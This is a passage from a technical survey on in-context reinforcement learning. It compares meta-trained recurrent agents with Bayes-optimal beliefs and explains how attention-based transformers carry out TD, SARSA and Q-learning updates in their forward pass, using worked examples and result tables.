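- dynamic bandits, in which the arms switch between better and worse odds;
- the Tiger task, in which one of two doors hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (+10), and the agent can pay 1 to listen for a noisy clue;
- a dynamic Tiger task, in which the tiger changes doors with a probability of 0.1 at each step;
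- an eleven-armed "oracle" bandit;
- a cart that has to find which end of a track is the goal from noisy readings of its distance.

The Tiger task needs a graded belief, which Alver and Precup's tasks did not. Opening a door gains reward on average only if the probability that it hides the treasure is above 100/110, or 0.909. If each clue is correct with a probability of 0.8, one clue gives a belief of 0.8, and two matching clues give 0.64/0.68, or 0.941. At an accuracy of 0.7, the agent needs at least three matching clues. In the dynamic version, the belief also weakens between clues, so after one step without a clue, a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

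Both agents came close to the optimal return on most tasks, but their states still differed on the bandits with fixed odds. The table gives the state dissimilarity of the bottleneck after training, in hundredths, for one version of each task. Lower numbers mean a closer match. The Tiger rows are for clues with an accuracy of 0.8.

| Task | Network to belief, RL² | Network to belief, predictive | Belief to network, RL² | Belief to network, predictive |
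|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit (symmetric) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive version is closer in every row when beliefs are mapped to network states, the direction that exposes superfluous distinctions. Results are mixed in the other direction. In the dynamic bandit and both Tiger tasks, a decoder could read the belief from RL² at least as accurately as from the predictive version. RL² already encoded the belief in these tasks, so prediction helped by removing extra information from the bottleneck. The bottleneck's small size can't explain this removal, because RL² had a bottleneck of the same size.

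The improvement is also confined to the bottleneck. The predictive agent's recurrent layer stayed far from the Bayes-optimal states. On the two-armed bandit, its belief-to-network dissimilarity was 21.37, compared with 11.43 for RL². So even this agent carries a cluttered memory from step to step and extracts something like a belief from it for the layers that choose actions.

### An agent that asks and then ignores the answer

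The oracle bandit is a harder version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed problem, in which one arm gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the last gives a clue to which arm is the good one. In the oracle bandit, the clue is a reward equal to a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 indicates arm 3. The agent must identify the good arm from the size of that reward alone. According to Kuo and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' network received its clue in a more structured form, with a separate signal for each arm.

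Each episode has six pulls. An agent that consults the oracle first and then pulls the good arm five times collects an average total reward of 25.55 before discounting. An agent that never consults the oracle and tries arms one by one until it finds the good one averages 14.4. Only the predictive version learned the optimal policy. RL² learned to consult the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently.

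Comparing RL²'s recurrent layer with its bottleneck suggests where this went wrong. When Kuo and colleagues mapped the recurrent layer to the exact belief, the average dissimilarity was only 0.0051, although it varied widely between runs. For the bottleneck, it was 0.0645. A decoder could thus largely recover the good arm from the agent's memory, even though the agent often pulled a different one. That information did not reach the action-choosing layers in a usable form.

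Kuo and colleagues also tested how well the agents handled new tasks. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with an accuracy of 0.7, then tested them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive version had a return of −15.94, close to the optimum, while RL² had −25.56. Kuo and colleagues attribute the gap to better representations, but RL² had not reached the optimal return on the training task either, so some or all of the gap may come from a worse policy. In a second test, they trained the agents on oracle bandits in which the good arm was always one of arms 1 to 5, then continued training with the good arm among arms 6 to 10. The predictive version learned the new arms much faster.

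To find out which part of the design was responsible, the researchers removed the penalty on changing the distribution. The match with the Bayes-optimal states became worse on most tasks, drastically so on the oracle bandit, although one measure improved slightly on the dynamic bandits. They then restored the penalty and let the reward signal train the recurrent layer alongside the predictions, which brought no consistent improvement. They conclude that prediction accounts for most of the benefit and that the penalty helps keep the states compact. On the oracle bandit, both the return and the match deteriorated when the bottleneck had only one or two dimensions, but the match stayed good at larger sizes up to 32.

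### What "implements a Bayes-optimal agent" can fairly mean

Mikulik and colleagues' results support the claim that, on small tasks and after histories like those in training, a well-trained network's state contains at least the information in the Bayes-optimal belief. Under these conditions, the network also updates that information as evidence arrives and acts about as well as an agent that uses the exact belief. The paper's title says that meta-trained agents "implement" Bayes-optimal agents, but the results don't establish full computational equivalence, because simulation worked reliably in only one direction. Mikulik and colleagues say that equivalence holds "to a large extent".

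The network may not be applying Bayes' rule, because other updates can yield nearly the same information. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the hidden state changes almost deterministically, a memory with linear updates can identify it with an error that shrinks towards zero. The exact belief gives the lowest possible error, but in such environments an agent loses little by using something simpler. In experiments by Hennig and colleagues, networks with just two units learned accurate values in a task whose exact belief has 25 components, even though a probe could recover much less of the belief from them than from larger networks.

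A representation can fall between a full Bayesian belief and a mere record of the inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel call a representation weakly probabilistic if a linear readout can extract the posterior but the network also keeps other information. This would suit an agent that may need the extra details later. The recurrent agents might have such representations too, but the simulation tests used nonlinear mappings, so they can't show that a linear readout would be enough. Weakly probabilistic representations didn't appear consistently in Kalburge and Lengyel's own networks.

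There is less evidence on whether the belief-like information causes the behaviour. The belief-to-network half of the simulation test comes closest to an intervention, because it puts a state derived from the exact belief into the network and checks the output. In the earlier study, this often changed the output. In the dynamic bandits of Kuo and colleagues, doing the same to the bottleneck made little difference to the return for either RL² or the predictive version, which suggests the belief was enough to produce good choices there. A more direct test would replace the belief mid-episode and check whether the agent's later choices follow the new one. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) includes a similar belief-patching experiment on transformers trained on sequences from interacting processes, for which the exact beliefs are known.

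Even if the network and the Bayes-optimal agent simulated each other perfectly, the test would not show how the network chooses its actions, because it compares only states and outputs, not the computation that links them. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues' Bayes-optimal agent did no planning during play. It looked up precomputed Gittins indices for its current counts and pulled the arm with the higher index. A network could match this agent either by using stored responses or by comparing plans before each pull.

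## Can a transformer run temporal-difference learning in its forward pass?

The tests on recurrent agents compared states and outputs but didn't show how the networks get from one to the other. Wang, Blaser and colleagues were able to answer that question for a simplified transformer by using its weights. Their network receives a record of an unfamiliar task and estimates the value of a given state under a fixed policy, but it doesn't choose actions. Each layer performs one TD update on the record, so all the updates happen in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers.

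### Attention without the softmax

A transformer holds its input as a row of columns, each a list of numbers. For every pair of columns, an attention layer computes a score that sets how much one column, the source, contributes to the other, the target. In standard attention, a function called softmax turns each target's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, so weights can be negative.

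If Z is the matrix of all the columns, each layer computes

new Z = Z + (1/n) · P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z)

where n is the number of columns in the context. The matrix Q determines the scores, and P determines what a source column passes on. M is a fixed mask that stops the last column, which holds the question, from acting as a source. Only P and Q are trained. Despite its name, linear attention is not a linear function of its input, because Z appears three times in the product.

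An earlier study, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), trained one such layer on linear regression. The trained weights approximately matched a construction that performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context. Those examples include the correct answers, but a record of states and rewards doesn't include the correct values, so an algorithm such as TD has to use its own estimates instead.

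### The prompt and the two matrices

Wang and colleagues describe each state by a feature vector φ with d numbers and estimate its value as V(s) = w·φ(s). Learning the values then means finding the vector w. Batch TD starts from w = 0 and repeats the update

new w = w + (α/n) Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ

The sum runs over the n transitions in the record. In each transition, φ belongs to the state the agent left, φ′ to the state it reached, and R is the reward. The expression in brackets is the TD error, and α is the step size.

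The prompt has one column for each transition, which stacks φ, γφ′ and R. The last column contains the features of the query state, whose value the network has to estimate, with zeros below them. The two matrices are

P = [0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1]

Q = [−I, I, 0; 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0]

Semicolons separate the rows, I is the identity matrix, and the three rows and columns of blocks correspond to the three parts of a prompt column.

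Because of the single 1 in P, a layer reads and changes only the bottom row of the prompt. This row starts out with the rewards, which are also the TD errors as long as every estimate is zero. The matrix Q gives source column i and target column t the score

φᵢ · (γφ′ₜ − φₜ)

and the layer adds the average of error times score to the target's bottom entry. This keeps the errors up to date. When the error of transition i raises the estimate for its starting state, the error of transition t should rise if t leads to a similar state, and fall if t starts from one. The block I in Q produces the rise, and the block −I produces the fall.

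The query column has zeros in place of γφ′, so its score is −φᵢ·φ(query). Each error therefore affects the query state in proportion to how similar that state's features are to those of the state where the error occurred. These amounts add up in the query's bottom entry with a minus sign, which the network's output reverses.

Wang and colleagues prove that the output after l layers is exactly w·φ(query), where w is the result of l batch TD updates with step size 1. Multiplying both blocks of Q by α changes the step size. Replacing α with a more general matrix gives a variant called preconditioned TD. In a numerical check of the proof, the network and the algorithm agreed to about ten decimal places after 40 layers.

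A researcher who probed the activations for the vector w would be looking for something the network never explicitly stores. The activations contain only the current errors and the running estimate for the query.

### Two states, three layers

Suppose a task has two states, A and B. The agent moves from A to B with a reward of 0 and from B to A with a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. The features are one-hot, with A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), so w is a list of the two values. The record contains each transition once, and the step size is 1.

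The column for A to B is (1, 0, 0, 0.9, 0), and the column for B to A is (0, 1, 0.9, 0, 1). In the first layer, the only error is the reward of 1 on the move from B to A. Averaging this error over the two transitions raises the estimate for B to 0.5 and leaves the estimate for A at 0. The same layer updates the errors. The move from A to B now leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so its error becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second layer adds half of this to the estimate for A.

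| After layer | Error, A to B | Error, B to A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.453 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.45 | 0.976 |

The true values satisfy V(A) = 0.9 × V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × V(A), which gives 4.74 for A and 5.26 for B. The estimates after three layers are far from these values.

### How depth limits learning

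Each layer performs one update, so the number of layers limits how much the network can learn from a record in one pass. In the example, the two true values add up to 10, and each layer closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between the estimated total and 10. Closing 90 per cent of the initial gap takes 45 layers.

The estimated difference between the two states becomes accurate much faster. B is worth 0.526 more than A, and the estimate is already 0.5 after one layer and correct to three decimals after three. Liu and Olshevsky (2020) prove a related general result in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*. As the discount approaches 1, their bound on TD's error grows without limit only for the part of the error that is the same in every state. They point out that this shared offset doesn't matter when an agent uses values to improve its policy. A shallow network's estimates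 could therefore be far too low and still rank the states correctly.

A larger step size helps only up to a point. In the example, a step size of 2 replaces each old estimate entirely with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so after L layers the estimate is the discounted sum of the next L rewards. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) analyse this form of the update in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. At this step size, three layers recover 27 per cent of the total value and 22 layers recover 90 per cent. Above a step size of about 2.1, the estimates diverge.

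A network can get around the limit by running the same layer repeatedly. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) let a single layer append its output to the prompt as a new column and then run again, much as a language model writes out intermediate steps. The new column does contain w, and they prove that each round adds one batch TD update. The error shrinks geometrically to a floor set by the length of the record, since more computation cannot make up for transitions the agent never saw. When they trained such a layer on 5,000 tasks with 16 rounds each, its weights came close to the constructed ones.

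### Why TD is not gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a function by repeatedly moving in the direction in which it falls fastest. For value estimates, an obvious function to lower is the average squared TD error. Each error depends on two estimates, one for the state the agent left and one for the state it reached, so gradient descent changes both. This gives the residual gradient method:

new w = w + (α/n) Σ (TD error) · (φ − γφ′)

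TD leaves out the γφ′ term, so it moves the estimate for the earlier state towards the later one without also moving the later one. In the two-state example, the first residual gradient step gives −0.45 for A and 0.5 for B. The unexpected reward on the transition from B to A correctly raises the estimate for B, but it also lowers the estimate for A, whose true value is 4.74. After that, each residual gradient step closes only 0.5 per cent of the gap between the sum of the two estimates and its true value, a tenth of TD's rate.

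Liu and Olshevsky explain why TD is not, in general, gradient descent on any function. If an update is a gradient, then for any two states, the effect of the first state's estimate on the second's update must equal the effect of the second's estimate on the first's update. In a cycle of three states where A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A, B's estimate affects A's update, but A's estimate has no effect on B's update, so the TD update is not a gradient.

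Reversible chains, in which the agent moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back, are an exception. TD does follow a gradient on these chains, a result that Liu and Olshevsky credit to Ollivier. The two-state example is reversible, so it does not show the difference. For other chains, Liu and Olshevsky prove that the average TD update makes the same progress towards its final estimates as the gradient of a certain function would, even though it points in a different direction. That function combines the squared error of the values with the squared error of the differences in value between successive states. A network that runs TD can therefore get steadily closer to good estimates without doing gradient descent on any function of them.

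### What training finds

Wang and colleagues trained their networks on randomised versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test environment for value estimation. Its states form a line, and the agent moves forward one or two states at each step. From the last state it jumps to a random one. Each task had ten states with four features each, and they drew new transition probabilities, rewards and features for each task. The context contained 30 transitions, and the discount was 0.9.

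The main network had three layers that shared the same P and Q. With four features, each matrix is 9 by 9, which makes 162 weights in total. All the weights started at random values, and the researchers didn't force any of them to be zero.

The outer loop, called reinforcement pretraining, was itself a form of TD. The network estimated the value of one state and then, from a context shifted by one step, the value of the next. Training changed the weights to reduce the TD error between the two estimates. The researchers made 320 such updates on each of 4,000 tasks and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds.

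Averaged over the seeds, the trained matrices closely matched the construction. In P, the bottom-right entry grew while the others stayed near zero. In Q, the two upper blocks approached −I and I, and the rest stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues rescaled both matrices before comparing them, because multiplying P by a number and dividing Q by the same number doesn't change the network's output. The comparison therefore shows the form of the update but not its step size. They separately compared the network's estimates with those of batch TD using a tuned step size, and the two were close. The same held for a larger version with 20 states and eight features.

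Networks with two and four layers also converged on this pattern. With one layer, the block I in Q disappeared, which makes sense because that block only prepares the errors for the next layer. When each of three layers had its own weights, the block was weaker in later layers, perhaps partly for the same reason. These networks still behaved much like batch TD.

The networks could have learned the residual gradient method instead. Wang and colleagues prove that adding two more blocks, I and −I, to the second row of Q turns the construction into that method, but training left these blocks near zero. They compare this with reinforcement learning research, where TD also usually beats the simple residual gradient. The two-state example suggests a more specific reason, which is that a network with only three updates would gain little from a method that learns ten times more slowly.

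They also constructed weights for TD(λ), which passes errors back to earlier states, using a different mask, and for a version of TD that uses average instead of discounted reward, using an extra attention head and memory row. They did not test whether training would produce either set of weights.

The choice of architecture had already ruled out most other algorithms. Linear attention can do little except average products of the prompt's entries, and a TD update is such an average. Wang and colleagues show that a linear recurrent network cannot compute a TD update because it cannot form these products. They also trained a nonlinear recurrent network on the same 4,000 tasks, and its estimates got worse as the context grew. But this network had only four units in each of its three layers, far fewer than the recurrent agents that tracked beliefs, so its failure doesn't show that recurrent networks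 cannot learn TD.

The result also differs from the Bayesian account of meta-training, which assumes that the network has enough capacity for the optimal solution. A Bayesian estimator would use all the structure in the task distribution, such as the fact that every move goes forward one or two states until the chain restarts. With 162 weights and three layers, the network has little capacity for this, and it learned a general method that uses none of that structure.

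### Why the training tasks have to vary

Wang and colleagues did not find the TD pattern when they kept the transitions or the features the same in all tasks.

The two-state example shows how a network can do without repeated updates in such a case. Suppose every task has the same two states, features and transitions, and only the rewards differ. The values are then always

V(A) = 5.26 × R(A) + 4.74 × R(B)

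V(B) = 4.74 × R(A) + 5.26 × R(B)

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for leaving A and B. A single layer could store these four numbers in Q and give the exact values at once. Formally, this would still count as one step of preconditioned TD, but the knowledge of which state follows which would be in the weights and not in the context. Such a network would fail as soon as the transitions changed. When transitions and features vary, no fixed set of numbers works for all tasks, so the network has to use the transitions in its context.

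Studies of transformers that learn prediction tasks from examples in the context have found a similar dependence on variety. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), more diverse training tasks shifted transformers from memorising the tasks to a general solution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of tasks from how widely they are spread. Each task was a linear function, pictured as a point on a sphere, and training used only the points within a certain angle of one pole. Once this angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers could also solve unseen tasks from the opposite side of the sphere. The threshold stayed about the same across different numbers of dimensions.

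*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that diverse training can produce networks that succeed on tasks that had zero probability in training. A Bayesian agent can't do this if its prior excludes the task, but a network that runs TD can to some degree, because it provably performs TD updates on any prompt in the right format.

### A proof for one layer

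The training experiments show that TD emerges but don't explain why. Wang and colleagues partially explain this for single-layer networks. They analyse the average outer-loop update, assuming that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards. They also assume that reordering the features or flipping their signs doesn't change their distribution. Features that are random numbers between −1 and 1 meet these conditions.

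They consider the set of all weights in which P is zero except for its bottom-right entry, η, and Q is zero except for two blocks, with c times the identity in the top left and c′ times the identity directly below it. They prove that this set is invariant, meaning that once the weights are in it, every further update keeps them there.

The proof relies on symmetry. Every task has an equally likely mirror image in which all the features have the opposite sign. If the weights are in the set, features affect the network's output only through products of two features, so the output is the same for both tasks. But the updates that would make the other entries in P's bottom row nonzero have opposite signs in the two tasks, so they cancel on average. Flipping the sign of one feature at a time shows that the off-diagonal entries of the two blocks in Q stay at zero. Reordering the features shows that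 the entries on each diagonal stay equal.

The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches this set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Some networks in the set also don't run TD, which requires c′ to be zero. If η = 0, the network's estimate is always zero. If η = 1, c = −1 and c′ = 1, the network performs the first step of the residual gradient method. So the theorem cannot explain why training produces TD rather than the residual gradient method.

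The single-layer case also omits the main feature of TD, which is using the estimate for the next state to update the current one. All estimates are zero before the first update, so the TD errors are just the rewards. The evidence that deeper networks use next-state estimates comes from their trained weights, not from this proof. Zhao and colleagues prove that training converges to the TD update if the tasks are diverse enough, but their proof is for an auxiliary objective rather than the training that Wang and colleagues used.

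### How far the result reaches

The evidence is unusually complete for these small networks because their weights show what they compute. But they only evaluate a fixed policy, while an agent must also choose actions and explore.

The researchers also built part of the TD computation into the input. Each column contains a state's features, its successor's features already multiplied by the discount, and the reward. The mask separates the query from the record. An agent like RL² receives a stream of states, actions and rewards, so it would have to assemble these pairs itself before it could compute a TD error.

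Most of the tasks were tiny, but Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, using 10,000 tasks with different physical properties and a context of 250 transitions. The TD pattern emerged again, with some noise. However, the features and rewards were still random numbers, and the researchers didn't test large environments such as Atari games.

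Linear attention is a further simplification. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a similar construction for regression and warns against using it to explain how practical transformers learn, because those transformers violate its assumptions. The warning applies less to the networks of Wang and colleagues, whose trained weights match the TD construction, but it does apply to any inference from those networks to large language models. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the TD construction to softmax attention, with a modified update.

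The outer loop also used TD, but it adjusts weights after comparing two outputs and does not specify how the layers should compute them. Training with TD therefore does not by itself explain why the network would run TD in its forward pass.

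## Does the temporal-difference result extend to standard attention and to choosing actions?

The networks that Wang, Blaser and colleagues analyzed used linear attention and only estimated values. They were also trained with a form of TD, which might have been why they ran TD in the forward pass. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, checked this by training a second set of networks with Monte Carlo instead.

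Monte Carlo training moves the network's estimate for a state towards the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. Unlike TD training, it never compares one estimate with another. The networks had 30 layers that shared P and Q, and each trained on 20,000 randomised versions of Boyan's chain. Averaged over 20 runs per method, the weights from both TD and Monte Carlo training matched the TD construction, with mild noise. The network's inner algorithm therefore isn't copied from the algorithm that trains it.

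### What it means for TD to minimise the training loss

Wang and colleagues also prove that the TD weights are a global minimiser of a loss called the norm of the expected update:

J = ‖ average of (r + γ·v(s′) − v(s)) · ∇v(s) ‖

Here v(s) is the network's output for state s, and ∇v(s) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that output fastest. The average is over tasks and states. J measures the size of the average update that TD training makes to the weights. When J is zero, training leaves the weights unchanged on average. The theorem is that J at the TD weights approaches zero as the number of layers goes to infinity. A matching result holds for Monte Carlo training.

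The proof requires a prompt that lists every state once, with one-hot features, its reward, and the average features of the states that can follow it. An agent in an unfamiliar task wouldn't know these averages. The theorem also assumes linear attention, identical layers, and weight matrices with many entries fixed in advance.

Under these conditions, each layer replaces the old estimate of a state's value with its reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After L layers, the average TD error is at most γ^L times the largest reward, while the gradient grows roughly as L² at most, so their product approaches zero in very deep networks. With 30 layers and a discount of 0.9, however, γ^L is 0.042 and the main factor in the gradient bound, (L² + L)/2, is 465. The product is about 20, so the bound is too loose to tell us much about networks of the size that Wang and colleagues trained.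 At 200 layers, the product is about 0.00001.

TD is also only one of the minimisers. Any weights make J vanish if their estimates become exact quickly enough as layers are added. The residual gradient method should qualify, given a small enough step size, so the theorem doesn't explain why training produces TD instead. The slowness of the residual gradient method is still the better explanation, even at this depth. In the two-state example, 30 residual gradient updates close 14 per cent of the gap between the estimated and true totals, compared with 79 per cent for TD.

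Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for their single layer that runs repeatedly and appends its output to the prompt. Their version works with sampled transitions and doesn't need the average next features, but it assumes that all the training records come from one task.

### Softmax attention shares out the errors

*Beyond Linear Attention* gives a version of TD that works with the positive weights of softmax attention, called weighted softmax TD:

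new v(s) = v(s) + Σ K(s, sₖ) · δₖ

The sum runs over the transitions in the record, δₖ is the TD error of transition k, and sₖ is the state where that transition began. K is the softmax weight, proportional to exp(x(s)·x(sₖ)), where x(s) is the feature vector of state s. Each error therefore changes the estimates of all states, most strongly for states similar to sₖ.

In the two-state example, the first error is the unexpected reward of 1 on the move from B to A. With one-hot features, B scores 1 with itself and 0 with A. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and it turns these scores into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The estimate for B therefore rises to 0.731 and the estimate for A to 0.269. With linear attention, the estimate for A stayed at zero in the first layer because its score was zero.

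Two attention heads, attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, compute the update. Each prompt column holds a state's features, the reward that followed, and two memory slots that start empty. The slots are for the state's estimated value and the discounted value of the next state. These two values and the reward give the TD error.

For each state, the current-value head adds the weighted sum of these errors to the first slot. The target-value head computes the same sums, multiplies them by γ, and writes each one into the second slot of the column to its left. That column belongs to the previous state in the record, whose update uses the new value of its successor. The prompt therefore doesn't have to pair each state with the features of the next one, as it did in the original construction. But the researchers built in the shift to the left as a fixed operation, so the network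 doesn't have to learn it.

### How narrowly attention has to focus

Spreading errors to other states can corrupt their estimates. The convergence theorem rules this out by requiring every state to put more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention weight on transitions that start from that state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this means more than 95 per cent.

The figure follows from a worst case. Suppose every estimate is wrong by at most 1, and a share m of a state's attention goes to itself. One update leaves 1 − m of the state's own error uncorrected. It can also add up to 1 − m from the errors of other states and up to 0.9 from errors in the estimates of the next states. The total is 0.9 + 2(1 − m), which is below 1 only if m is above 0.95. If it is, and the record includes every state, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer until it reaches a floor, which is lower for longer records.

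This is a strict requirement. With ten equally common states, the exponential of a state's score with itself must be 171 times the exponential of its score with any other state. A network that meets this requirement treats each state almost separately and loses most of the benefit of recognising similar states.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the two-state example the share is only 73 per cent, yet the estimates still converge to the true values. Each layer reduces the error in their sum by 10 per cent and the error in their difference by 88 per cent.

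### What training with softmax produced

The training experiments used three layers with shared weights, contexts of ten transitions, and 3,000 Boyan's chains for each of five random seeds. The outer loop again trained with TD. The researchers fixed some weights at zero, so that a layer could write only to the two value slots and attention could depend only on the features.

The remaining weights moved towards the construction. The value row gave positive weight to the reward and to the next state's value, and negative weight to the current value, as a TD error requires. The matrix used to compute the attention scores became nearly diagonal, so that states with the same features attended to each other most. The value row began to take the right form only after attention had become moderately focused.

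This is weaker evidence than the linear-attention result. The researchers displayed the training step at which the weights most resembled the construction, so the result shows that training comes close to TD at some point, but not that it settles there. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with fewer weights fixed at zero, but to save time they forced 68 to 80 per cent of each column's attention onto itself.

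*Beyond Linear Attention* gives its own proof that the construction minimises the norm of the expected update when the context length goes to infinity first and then the depth. Before a constant factor, one term of the bound is L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the context length. For three layers and ten transitions, this term is about 178, which is too large for the theorem to explain the results in these small networks.

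### From judging a policy to improving it

All the networks discussed so far evaluate a given policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) uses two textbook algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic, to extend the result to control.

SARSA estimates the value of taking a particular action in a particular state, written Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). Its name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The update is

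new w = w + (α/n) Σ [r + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] · φ(s, a)

This is batch TD applied to pairs of states and actions. It becomes a control method because the agent usually takes the action with the highest current Q and occasionally explores by choosing at random. Changing w changes the agent's behaviour, which generates the data for the next update.

In actor-critic, the critic estimates the values of states by TD, and the actor keeps a preference for each action and converts these preferences into action probabilities. After each action, the algorithm multiplies the critic's TD error by a vector g and adds a fraction of the result to the actor's parameters. The vector g is the features of the chosen action minus the probability-weighted average of the features of all available actions. An action therefore becomes more likely when its outcome is better than the critic's estimate.

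### The TD error as an attention weight

Liang and Lai construct a single linear-attention layer that performs one SARSA update exactly. Each column of the prompt describes one transition and contains φ(s, a), γφ(s′, a′) and r. The last column contains a 1 and the current w. The score matrix multiplies the reward by the 1, the next pair's features by w, and the current pair's features by −w, so the score between a transition and the last column is

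r + γ·w·φ(s′, a′) − w·φ(s, a)

which is the TD error. The layer then multiplies each transition's features φ(s, a) by this score, averages the results, scales them by α and adds them to w. A transition with a TD error of 0.4, for example, gets an attention weight of 0.4, and the layer moves w in the direction that raises the estimate for the current pair.

The construction for actor-critic is similar, but its prompt must already contain the vector g for each transition. When Liang and Lai supplied only the features of the chosen action instead of g, the trained network levelled off at an average return of about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the real algorithm. It still learned the critic's update exactly, but it couldn't compute g without the features of the other actions.

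### Training by copying a teacher

Liang and Lai used supervised pretraining for this network. For each training context, they calculated the correct SARSA update and trained the network to reduce the squared distance between its output and that update. Finding SARSA in the weights is therefore less surprising than it would be if the network had learned from reward.

But the theory of training is stronger than in the original TD paper, which proved only that training stays within a certain set of weights once it reaches that set. Liang and Lai prove that training reaches the SARSA weights if it starts close enough to them, and that the loss then falls exponentially. The suitable weights form a curve, since multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number doesn't change the output, and training converges to a point on this curve. The theorem assumes infinitely small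 training steps and training data varied enough that an error in any of the weights affects the output and two errors can't cancel each other out.

In the experiments, the weights that mattered began at small random values, and training still found the construction. The tasks had nine states, four actions, random transitions and rewards, and a discount of 0.5. After 100 tasks, the cosine similarity between the learned score weights and the SARSA construction was 0.411, and after 5,000 tasks it was 1.000. (A value of 1 means that the two agree except for scale.)

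Liang and Lai then froze the networks and tested them on 100 unseen tasks. The table gives the average return after 100 updates in each task. SARSA itself scored 0.403. ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, is an intermediate case.

| Type of attention | After 100 training tasks | After 500 | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one head | 0.290 | 0.387 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
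| ReLU, one head | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| ReLU, two heads | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.402 |
| Softmax, one head | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Softmax, two heads | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.136 |

The linear network matched its teacher after 5,000 tasks. The actor-critic version also matched its own teacher, at 0.39. The same frozen SARSA network also worked on a three-by-three grid with a cliff in the middle, although it had never trained on a grid. Its final policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA's. The best possible policy takes 4.50 steps, and random moves take 52.84.

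### Why softmax succeeds in one case and fails in the other

The softmax networks stayed below 0.14 however long they trained. The apparent conflict with *Beyond Linear Attention* comes from how the two constructions use attention. In weighted softmax TD, the attention weights measure how similar two states are, and the TD errors are the content being weighted. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, which works for similarities. In Liang and Lai's construction, the attention weights are the TD errors themselves, which have to be negative when an outcome is worse than expected.

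Suppose two transitions have errors of 0.4 and −0.4. SARSA weights each transition's features by its error, so it adds the first transition's features to w and subtracts the second's. Softmax turns these weights into 0.69 and 0.31, so it adds both. If both errors are zero, SARSA doesn't change w, but softmax gives each transition a weight of 0.5 and still adds their features.

The ReLU results support this explanation. One ReLU head loses the negative errors, but two heads can recover them, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. In the table, one head levelled off at 0.219 and two heads reached the teacher's score. Liang and Lai note that a softmax network could approximate the update with more heads, so their result concerns this update in very small networks and doesn't show that softmax transformers can't learn control.

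### The part of the agent outside the network

Liang and Lai's network outputs a new w but never chooses an action. Ordinary code then calculates the Q values, picks actions in the environment for 20 steps, and writes the transitions and the new w into the next prompt. The code therefore handles memory, exploration and decisions. In an RL² agent, the network has to do all three as well as implement the update rule.

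A later paper, *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026), studies Q-learning, which differs from SARSA in using the best available next action instead of the one the agent took. An agent can therefore learn a good policy from the records of a poor one. In the paper's two-layer network, the first layer uses softmax attention to compare the next actions by their estimated values, and the second uses linear attention to apply the update.

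Softmax suits the first job because it can approximate picking the maximum. If two actions have values of 0.5 and 0.3, dividing the values by a "temperature" of 0.2 before the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and a weighted average of 0.446. At a temperature of 0.05, the average is 0.496, close to the true maximum of 0.5. But lower temperatures make training harder. Mo and colleagues prove that, close to the solution, the worst-case number of training steps grows as the fifth power of 1/temperature, so halving the temperature multiplies that number by 32.

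After training on 46.4 million tasks at a temperature of 0.2, the learned weights matched the construction, including the part that compares actions. But the prompt lists the features of every possible next action, and a fixed mask marks which candidates belong to which transition. The comparison only helps to form the learning target, and code outside the network still chooses the actions. The network was again trained to copy a teacher's updates.

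### Has anyone found a control algorithm after training on reward alone?

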